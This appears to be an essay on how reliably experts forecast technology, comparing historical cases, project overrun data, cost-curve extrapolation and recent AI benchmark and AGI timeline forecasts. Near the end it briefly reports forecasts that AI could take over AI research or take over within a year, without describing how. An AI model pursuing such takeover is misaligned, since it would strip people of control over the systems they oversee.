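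To measure C for themselves, the brothers built a wind tunnel from a wooden box six feet long. In about two months at the end of 1901 they tested more than 200 model wings and learned that long narrow wings lift better than short wide ones. Their 1902 glider was about twice as efficient as any earlier one, and they made nearly 1,000 glides with it that autumn. They also replaced its fixed tail with a movable rudder, which largely solved the problem of balance and steering. By December 1902, whatever Wilbur had believed in August 1901 was out of date. The brothers had calculated what the airplane needed, so when they wrote to engine makers that month, they could ask for a motor of eight horsepower that weighed no more than 200 pounds.

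The Wrights kept few secrets at this stage. An engineering journal published Wilbur's lecture in December 1901, and the brothers shared their wind-tunnel tables with Octave Chanute, the best-connected flight enthusiast in America. Outsiders instead judged the prospects of flight by Langley, who had far more money and an engine more than four times as powerful, but whose pilot had never flown. The Wrights' success did not convince outsiders at once. *They Wouldn't Believe* (Kelly, 1955) argues that American journalists missed the story because they could not believe that men had flown. In *Wilbur Wright*, the writer says he went to Le Mans in August 1908, more than four and a half years after the first flight, to see for himself what he had "hitherto doubted".

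Fermi's decisive measurements were counts of neutrons. A uranium nucleus releases two or three neutrons when it splits, but many of them escape or are absorbed by other atoms without causing another split. The reaction's growth depends on k (unrelated to the k in the lift formula), the average number of further splits that each split causes. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

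In early 1939 nobody had measured how many neutrons each split released. By that spring, experiments in New York and Paris had shown that it was about two or more, which removed one of the main reasons for Fermi's doubt. He then stacked uranium and graphite in piles, put a neutron source at the bottom and measured how quickly the neutrons thinned out higher up. From this he could work out k for a pile so large that hardly any neutrons would escape. In 1941 k was 0.87, so 1,000 splits would lead to only about 250 ten generations later. Purer materials raised it to 1.007 by the summer of 1942. Fermi then knew that a big enough pile would sustain a chain reaction, and he achieved one on 2 December.

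An outsider would not have noticed the difference between 0.87 and 0.99, because neither produces a chain reaction. Physicists also stopped publishing such results in 1940, and the project was so secret that Harry Truman learned its purpose only when he became president.

### What the cases can support about AGI

These stories refute the argument that AGI must be far off because eminent researchers say so. They can't show how often such researchers are wrong, and they don't justify shortening an AGI timeline by applying Wilbur's ratio of 0.05 to it. But a skeptic who rejects the Wright and Fermi stories as hand-picked can't treat Brooks's list of executives' failed predictions about driverless cars as a fair sample either, because he chose it to illustrate hype.

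The cases also concern only when a capability first appeared, not when it came into wide use. The Wrights' first flight lasted 12 seconds, and the first scheduled passenger airline began ten years later. AGI could likewise arrive earlier than experts expect and still take a long time to change the economy.

Secrecy may matter more now than when Aird wrote. He thought the bomb project was a poor guide because AI companies were, if anything, worryingly open. Kokotajlo replied that their openness would matter when the crucial advances happened, and that OpenAI had already started to become less open. The leading companies have since stopped publishing most details of how they train their best models, so outsiders today are somewhere between the positions of the Wrights' contemporaries and Fermi's.

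The builders' confidence is also harder to interpret for AGI. By the summer of 1942 Fermi could tell from one number that a reactor would work, and he knew why the threshold was 1. AI companies measure their models in many ways, but they have no agreed quantity with a known threshold for AGI. Their private knowledge may therefore justify less certainty than Fermi's did.

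## What larger samples of technology forecasts show

People remember the forecasts that missed badly, in either direction, so measuring how late technology usually is requires collecting many forecasts or projects, including successes, and scoring them all by the same rule. Several groups of researchers have done this, and their results differ widely.

### Technologies forecast for 2000 and 2020

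In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight technologists grade each forecast on a five-point scale. About 45% of the forecasts had an average grade in the top two categories, which he counted as accurate.

About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in computing and communications were judged correct, compared with fewer than half in other fields. They were right about business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and wrong about human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend.

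Kahn and Wiener were probably far too confident. They wrote that they would agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) takes this to mean that they expected 90–95% of the innovations to arrive on time. He points out that they gave odds as good as five to one, or 83%, to some innovations on a separate "less likely" list, so they must have considered the main list safer than that. On this reading, they were about 90% sure of dates that were slightly too early even for median forecasts.

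The study has two main weaknesses. Many of the forecasts were vague, so the judges often disagreed. Also, nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same 100 innovations, so we can't tell whether 45% was a good score given how hard they were to predict.

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) ran a similar test on 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020, taken from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each system existed anywhere in the world, and could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. The 38 forecasts about information, such as sensors and cyberwarfare, averaged 0.87, and the 43 about physical things, such as weapons and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

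The test counted a single system that had passed its trials as a success, even if no army had bought it, which made it easier for forecasts to succeed. But Kott and Perconti also made it harder by rewriting "possible, if research succeeds" as "will be available". Some forecasts contradicted each other. The novel put an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while another book said that neither aircraft nor ground vehicles would have such guns. Kott and Perconti think a more serious limitation is that they did not count the important technologies that all five sources missed.

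Neither study can be used to calculate a delay ratio, because both scored a technology that arrived decades before the deadline the same as one that just made it. Both found that forecasts about information technology were much more accurate than the rest. Computing may be a special case, since *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that under half of the predictions Americans made in those years had come true or were coming true, and that technical expertise hardly helped.

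### How often forecasters get the date right

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) scored the accuracy of forecast dates. They counted a forecast as successful if its date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast had to come true between years 7 and 13, a delay ratio of 0.7 to 1.3. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all.

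Mullins, a member of the same team, repeated the exercise for forecasts of ten years or more. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents about technology, population, the economy and other subjects. Of the technology forecasts, 37% succeeded, and longer horizons made no difference. The gap between this and the earlier 14% shows how much the result depends on which documents researchers choose.

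Forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time and those based on expert opinion 16%, compared with an estimated 21% for random guesses. But nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, so their low success rate may reflect that report more than experts in general.

Both studies found that forecasters named dates that were too late about as often as dates that were too early. This is weak evidence against the idea that technology usually runs late, because the researchers could measure an error in years only if the event had happened. Mullins's main analysis therefore left out nearly 190 of the 423 forecasts from this comparison because they had not come true, and any that still come true will be late. The expert forecasts that came true did so about six years early on average, but that average is misleading because it covers only 19 of the 58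 expert forecasts.

### Overruns in large projects

Construction and software projects have better records because their owners write down a budget and a completion date before starting. In *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) compared the final costs of 11,011 projects, adjusted for inflation, with the estimates made at the decision to build. The table shows six of their 23 project types.

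| Project type | Projects | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Information technology (IT) | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

A separate study at Boston University put the average overrun for nuclear plants at 102.5%, which is reasonably close.

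More than four in five IT projects stayed within 50% of their budgets, so a small number of extreme overruns must account for most of the 73% average. Above some threshold, the share of projects whose cost exceeds x times the estimate is proportional to x^(−α). If α is 3, doubling x cuts that share to an eighth, so extreme overruns are rare. If α is 1, doubling x only halves the share, and the average doesn't converge as the sample grows, because eventually the sample will include an overrun large enough to move it. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) found that IT was the only one of the 23 project types with an α of 1 or less.

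Delays are less extreme than cost overruns. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found that the worst sixth of 1,471 IT projects cost three times their budgets on average, but took only about 70% longer than planned (a delay ratio of 1.7). *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) found that public-sector projects took 24% longer than planned on average.

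The best schedule data come from nuclear projects, mostly power plants. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (Budzier, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2018) covers 200 such projects. Their median delay ratio was 1.4, about the same as for the Space Shuttle's first flight and Christiano's 2016 bet on driverless cars. One project in five had a ratio above 2.0, and one in twenty above 2.6.

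These ratios probably understate the risk for AGI. Budzier and colleagues studied projects that were finished or nearly finished, which leaves out abandoned plants. The schedules also start at the decision to build, when engineers already have a design they expect to work. Nobody has such a design for AGI. First-of-a-kind reactors would be a closer comparison, but Oxford Global Projects, the consultancy that keeps the nuclear data, has schedules for only five. Those were less delayed than later reactors, though the consultancy considers five too few for a reliable estimate.

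*The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg et al., 2025) reports that projects rated 10 out of 10 for uniqueness had cost overruns 45 percentage points higher, on average, than those rated 1. Whenever the researchers thought they had found a truly unique project, they later found a precedent. These results are relevant to the objection that AGI is too unusual for any of these comparisons. If AGI resembles the projects in the study, its apparent uniqueness is a reason to expect more trouble.

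### Why repeated work overruns less

A solar farm is built from identical cells, which are joined into panels and then into arrays. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call such projects modular and argue that they are predictable because builders repeat the same step many times.

One reason is that small delays average out. Suppose that installing a panel takes an hour, give or take half an hour, and that the delays are independent. Installing 10,000 panels then takes 10,000 hours, give or take 50, an uncertainty of only 0.5%. A nuclear plant has fewer identical parts, and one late component can hold up everything else.

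Builders also learn from repetition. In the 1930s the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that each doubling of aircraft production cut the labor needed to build another aircraft by 20%. The cost of solar panels has fallen at the same rate per doubling, and ten doublings at that rate reduce a cost by 89%. Nuclear plants, which engineers mostly design for one site at a time, have tended to become more expensive as builders gained experience. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (Flyvbjerg 2021) argues that speed helps too. This is presumably because builders who repeat a step sooner also learn from it sooner. Falcon 9's frequent launches gave its builders far more chances to learn this way than the Shuttle's builders had.

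The explanation is plausible, but the statistical test of it is weak. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had no independent measure of modularity. They classified four project types as modular, and these were the four with the lowest average overruns, so it is unsurprising that the modular group averaged 12% and the others 54%. Pipelines make up most of the modular group and roads are in the other, though their average overruns are nearly the same (14% and 15%).

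AI development involves both repeated and one-off work. Filling data centers with thousands of identical chips is repeated work and should be fairly predictable. If AGI also requires a new idea, the search for it is not repeated work, and the solar record is little help in predicting how long it will take.

### Extending a cost curve

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested trend extrapolation on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. Their basic model is a random walk with drift:

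y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the logarithm of the cost in year t, and μ, the drift, is its average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The last term, n(t), is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K. Each year starts from the previous year's cost, so a shock that raises the cost in one year raises it by the same proportion in every later year.

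To forecast τ years ahead, one measures the average yearly change over the past m years and assumes it will continue. The forecast can go wrong because new shocks accumulate or because the measured slope was wrong to begin with. The average squared error, in units of K², is proportional to:

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from the shocks and the second from error in the estimated slope. The terms are equal when τ = m, so when a forecast extends further ahead than the data go back, a wrong slope is the larger source of error. With data on five yearly changes, the formula gives 1.2 for a one-year forecast and 100 for a twenty-year forecast. The typical error is proportional to the square root of these values, so it is about nine times as large for the twenty-year forecast.

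Farmer and Lafond then tested the model on past data. For every year they could, they fitted it to only the six years of costs up to then and compared its forecasts with what happened next. This gave 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as in the basic model, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. A version that allows for this fitted well. Forecasts of up to 11 years showed no significant bias, and over longer periods progress was slightly slower than predicted. This is the best evidence for the claim that the planning fallacy does not apply to trends.

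An unbiased forecast can still be very uncertain. From 1980 to 2013, solar panels became about 10% cheaper each year. If the trend continued, they would cost 82% less in 2030 than in 2013. With Farmer and Lafond's parameters, there was about a two-thirds chance that prices would fall by between 49% and 93%, and a 5% chance that they would not fall.

The test also somewhat overstates how well extrapolation works. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity. They chose which to drop using the full record, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen, so a trend that soon stopped was more likely to be left out. Experts did badly on nuclear power too, underestimating its cost in the United States by about a factor of three for decades.

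Forecasters can also tie costs to the amount produced instead of to time, as Theodore Wright did. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so the choice between them seldom makes much difference. But it matters if production stops, as it did in effect for fusion when governments stopped building larger machines.

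We also can't use a cost curve to predict when something new will become possible. The curve may continue as expected while the products that someone inferred from it fail to appear. Dan Luu graded the predictions of well-known futurists and found that only 7% of Ray Kurzweil's were accurate, although Kurzweil relied heavily on exponential trends.

### What each record implies for AGI

The table shows how a forecast of AGI in ten years would turn out if it followed the typical case in each body of data.

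| Record | Base rate | A ten-year AGI forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Technology costs (Farmer and Lafond) | No clear bias up to 11 years | About 10 years, with a wide margin on both sides |
| Public-sector IT (Budzier and Flyvbjerg) | Average delay ratio of 1.24 | About 12 years |
| Nuclear projects (Budzier and colleagues) | Median delay ratio of 1.4, one in five above 2.0 | 14 years, with one chance in five of more than 20 |
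| Dated technology forecasts (Fye and colleagues, up to ten years; Mullins, ten years or more) | About 38% and 37% within 30% of the date | A chance of just under 40% of arrival in years 7 to 13 |
| Innovations expected by 2000 (Albright) | 45% by the deadline, about 80% in computing | A 45% or 80% chance within 10 years |
| Military technology expected by 2020 (Kott and Perconti) | Average score of 0.76, or 0.87 for information technology | Roughly a 76% or 87% chance within 10 years |

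Which row applies depends on how the forecaster arrived at the ten years. A company that lists the steps to AGI has made a project plan, and should expect to run at least as late as builders of software and nuclear plants. Someone who extends a measured curve can cite Farmer and Lafond, but must also show that the curve measures progress toward AGI and say what level would count as reaching it. The results of Fye and Mullins suggest that an expert who offers a date without either kind of support gives little information about timing. Kahn and Wiener did well in computing probably because they were extending existing trends, so their success is weaker evidence for a forecast that depends on a breakthrough.

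None of these records justifies stretching a four-year forecast to forty years. That would be a delay ratio of 10, and only one nuclear project in twenty exceeded 2.6. A skeptic who expects a delay that long has to argue that AGI belongs with the cases the ratios leave out, such as abandoned plants and innovations that never arrived. Typical delay ratios cannot settle that argument, because it is about whether the current approach will work at all.

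## Forecasts of AI milestones and of AGI, 2016 to 2026

AI researchers also missed their forecast dates long before the current boom. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later said he had been misquoted. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the human mind before 2010. The delay ratios are now at least 3 for Simon, 7 for Minsky (using the full eight years) and 1.7 for Moravec.

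Moravec had estimated the brain's computing power and extended the trend in hardware prices to predict when computers would think like people. Computers became as fast and cheap as he expected, but nobody knew how to make them think that way.

These mistakes are famous, so they are no more representative than Wilbur Wright's remark that flight was fifty years away. More recently, researchers have collected and scored AI forecasts from large groups, and most of the errors are in the opposite direction.

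### Dates from company leaders

Musk, who also runs an AI company, guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year" (2025). In August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) treats this as the old forecast moved back two years, though the milestones differ somewhat because the new one leaves out physical work. In September Musk gave the end of 2027 or 2028 as the date when AI would outperform people in all fields, according to *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026).

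The 2024 forecast's delay ratio is already at least 1.5 and will be about 2.2 if the milestone arrives at the end of 2027. Marcus, a longtime critic of AI hype, offered to bet a million dollars against each forecast, but Musk didn't reply.

Anthropic predicted AGI by early 2027, a date that has not yet arrived. Redwood Research, in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, expected the prediction to be clearly wrong by the middle of 2027. Redwood also asked what probability Anthropic meant, because only some of the company's statements sound like more than 50%. Without an answer, nobody can tell whether a miss would show that Anthropic's median forecast was wrong or only that something it hoped for did not happen.

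In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) argues that company leaders have been only a little too optimistic about recent progress. As a rule of thumb, he says, what they promised in six months took between six and 18 months, which is a delay ratio of between 1 and 3. The upper end of that range is a substantial error, since only one nuclear project in twenty had a ratio above 2.6, although most of the driverless-car executives did no better.

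### What the LEAP panel expected

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the largest continuing effort to record such forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, started it in the summer of 2025 and surveys its members every month. The panel includes more than 330 computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy specialists, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. It also includes 60 superforecasters, people selected for outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. About a thousand members of the public answer the same questions.

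Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the experts disagree widely. About half the variation in their forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Nearly all the forecasts are far more conservative than AI company leaders' statements that superintelligence is imminent.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. His October 2026 review scores his own forecasts alongside everyone else's. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has a reason to conclude that the critics were too cautious. But he reports his own misses, and the panel's pages confirm some of his figures.

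The table compares the forecasts with what happened. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

| Measure | Panel's forecast | Todd's forecast | Outcome |
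|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Mostly lower than Todd's | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, end of 2026 | Experts 14% | 23% | At least 33% within weeks of the survey |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | See below | $100 billion by July 2026 |
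| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Mostly 4% | Range included the outcome | 5.7% |

Todd's account of the time horizon is slightly unfair to the panel. He writes that most people expected three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached this in April. But the experts' and superforecasters' medians in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* were a little higher. In May the testing organization METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which exceeded only the public's median. Still, the experts and superforecasters had expected only about 20 minutes more than that by December.

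For LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives at least 33%. A commenter there pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the experts' forecast of 14% meant solving about two problems, 33% meant five and 53% would mean eight. A few lucky answers can change the score a lot on such a small test, but the experts' forecast was too low on either figure.

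Todd also says that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. That is often true, but on time horizons, the median superforecaster expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2028, earlier than the experts (2030) and the public (2037).

The outcomes of three of his five formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges, and in the other two he predicted much slower progress than occurred. But he now thinks his median forecast for the revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may be too high.

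### Two delay ratios

In a survey run from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the LiveCodeBench Pro record to reach 33% at the end of 2030, about five years later. If a model reached that score by the end of 2025, the wait was at most six weeks, which gives a delay ratio of about 0.02.

In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would take 16 months to reach 32% on FrontierMath. It had passed that level by the end of the year, so his ratio was under 0.3. His longer-term forecast, 97% in 2030, also looks far too slow now that the score is 94%.

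Todd thinks he made two mistakes. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he didn't know whether this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. A score that doubles at a steady pace goes from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%. Someone who expects it to gain two percentage points at every step, as it did at the first, will predict 10% after four steps instead of 32%. The doubling must slow down as the score approaches 100%, but by then the score is already far above the forecast.

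### The same forecasters on climate technology

An earlier tournament allows a more direct test of whether people are more skeptical of AI than of other technologies. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 experts and superforecasters to predict events related to global threats, including AI and climate technology. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 questions to be settled.

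In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability, and AI experts 8.6%. Across this and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%.

Forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

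The superforecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in these two climate technologies, so general pessimism about technology can't explain both errors. The pattern supports the complaint that people hold AI to a harsher standard. But four AI results and two climate results are a small sample, and hydrogen plants and carbon capture are construction projects, which tend to run late.

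Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow trends, which made both rules hard to beat.

### The mathematics forecasts

The largest forecasting errors were in research mathematics. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

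In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved it, but that formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, the researchers forecast almost 30 years for something that took less than two, a delay ratio of about 0.06. That is close to Wilbur Wright's 0.05, but it comes from a survey of more than a thousand people rather than one discouraged remark. Todd picked a striking question from a long survey, so the result does not measure how wrong the researchers were in general.

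LEAP had asked a similar question in August and September 2025, whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Linear interpolation between the last two figures puts the median in 2038, so the delay ratio would be about 0.08. Todd, who was more optimistic than most about AI, gave only 7% by the end of 2027.

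Some who gave low probabilities pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. If solutions arrive at random, at an average rate of one per 25 years, the chance of at least one within t years is:

1 − e^(−t/25)

Counting from September 2025, this gives 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The experts' first two figures are almost the same as these. The experts may have reached theirs in other ways, but in effect they expected AI to add little to the human rate of progress until the 2030s. This is the kind of outside view recommended for rail tunnels and power plants, and it seems to have failed because the reference class contained only human mathematicians.

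Other panelists gave reasons specific to AI. One mathematician contrasted Olympiad problems, which gifted students can solve in an afternoon with known techniques, with Millennium problems, which can take up a whole career. Several thought that language models could not make deep conceptual breakthroughs and that AI would first need a new architecture. The optimists cited the Olympiad results and a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that its team was close to solving one of the Millennium problems. Outside the panel, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made a forecast in July 2025 of the progress in mathematics, which Marcus called "pure fantasy".

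The resolution criterion also affected the answers. The Clay Institute cannot award a prize until at least two years after publication, and some panelists thought this made the early dates almost impossible. A low probability for 2027 may therefore partly reflect the prize rules as well as a judgment about AI.

### What forecasters got right or overestimated

Another group forecast benchmark results much more accurately. At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, 421 readers of the website AI Digest predicted AI progress in 2025. Most were fairly junior in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

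| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
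| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents' forecasts were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Their revenue forecast was about half the true figure, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, when the real figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many also expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19 billion.

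They also expected the public to worry about AI sooner than it did. Todd and most other forecasters, of nearly every kind, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. A skeptic who predicted in early 2025 that AI would not transform the economy by late 2026 was right, even if they were badly wrong about mathematics.

### The pace of AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. The scenario contains many dated predictions, so the group can compare its pace with that of real events.

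In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gave a first estimate that progress was running at 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised this to 75% by July, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave 70–90% in August. If progress runs at a constant fraction of the predicted pace, the delay ratio is one divided by that fraction. The ratio is then about 1.5 for the February estimate and 1.1 to 1.4 for the August range, so the scenario is running about as late as an ordinary engineering project.

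The grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. In February, it was 58–66% when averaged over categories and 75% when averaged over individual predictions. The forecasters are also grading themselves, though their misses are specific enough for others to check. They expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. They expected China to merge its AI projects by the middle of 2026, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* counts as a miss. But they were too cautious about revenue, expecting the largest AI company to be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

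Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's authors had tried to describe what they thought most likely, so its date was also not a median. In AGI forecasts, the most likely year usually comes before the median because the remaining probability is spread over many later decades. When the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that newspapers later compared the old most likely year with a new median and so reported a larger delay than had occurred.

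### How AGI dates have moved

Nobody can score AGI forecasts yet, but their revisions are informative. The table gives medians except where it says otherwise.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Dates, with the year of each forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | About 2061 (2016), 2060 (2022), 2047 (2023) |
| The same researchers | Full automation of labor | 2164 (2022), 2116 (2023) |
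| Metaculus, a forecasting website | AGI, under several definitions | From about 50 years away to about 5 (2025) |
| Kokotajlo | AI that beats top experts at nearly everything | 2070 (2018), 2030 (late 2020), 2027 (late 2022), 2028 (April 2025), December 2030 (January 2026) |
| Lifland | The same | 2060 (2021), 2031 (April 2025), 2035 (January 2026) |
| AI Futures Project authors | The same | A 35–65% chance before 2028 (November 2026) |

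The first two rows are 69 years apart in the 2023 survey, though the questions are nearly equivalent. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to the time needed for deployment, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. People probably find it easier to imagine a machine doing any single task than one replacing every surgeon and teacher. Even with the same definition, asking the question differently moved the answers by 10 to 15 years.

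LEAP's definition of AGI requires a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost no more than five times as much as human labor. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that they would, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

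The 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives by 2100, and the 80% chance of that brings the probability of AGI by 2050 down to about 40%. The experts put the 75% point of their conditional forecast at 2065, so a straight line between the two dates puts the overall median at about 2057. The experts were also forecasting what a panel will agree about, which is not quite the same as forecasting what will happen. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct its wording of an earlier result because of this difference.

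The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 since late 2022, but between January 2025 and January 2026 he postponed it by almost four years, initially because Lifland and others convinced him that high benchmark scores would leave important gaps. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought forward his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system so useful that a company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. By August his median was November 2027, compared with January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland also allowed for a much longer wait, giving a 90% chance that an automated coder would arrive by October 2070.

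Lifland, Halstead and colleagues made a much larger revision in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Their main reason was METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speedup that large by November was below 4% under their most aggressive model.

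This forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Since August the group's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier ones were unclear about this, so part of the difference from January may come from the new assumption. If governments or companies pause AI development, a missed date will be as poor a test of the group's technical judgment as the 1998 date for a fusion plant was of its planners' judgment.

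Other forecasters moved in the same direction. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects further reactions to METR's report. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Christiano, who lost the driverless-car bets, thinks AIs could take over within six to 12 months. These revisions shouldn't count as independent evidence, because many of them respond to one report about one company.

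Forecasters can reasonably revise their dates often, but if they can predict which way the next revision will go, they should already have included it in the current forecast. A median should still drift slightly later in any year when little happens, because that year has passed without AGI. When a date repeatedly moves the same way by large amounts, however, as Musk's dates move later and the AI researchers' dates have recently moved earlier, the forecaster has probably been correcting too little each time.

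### Why early benchmarks don't settle the date of AGI

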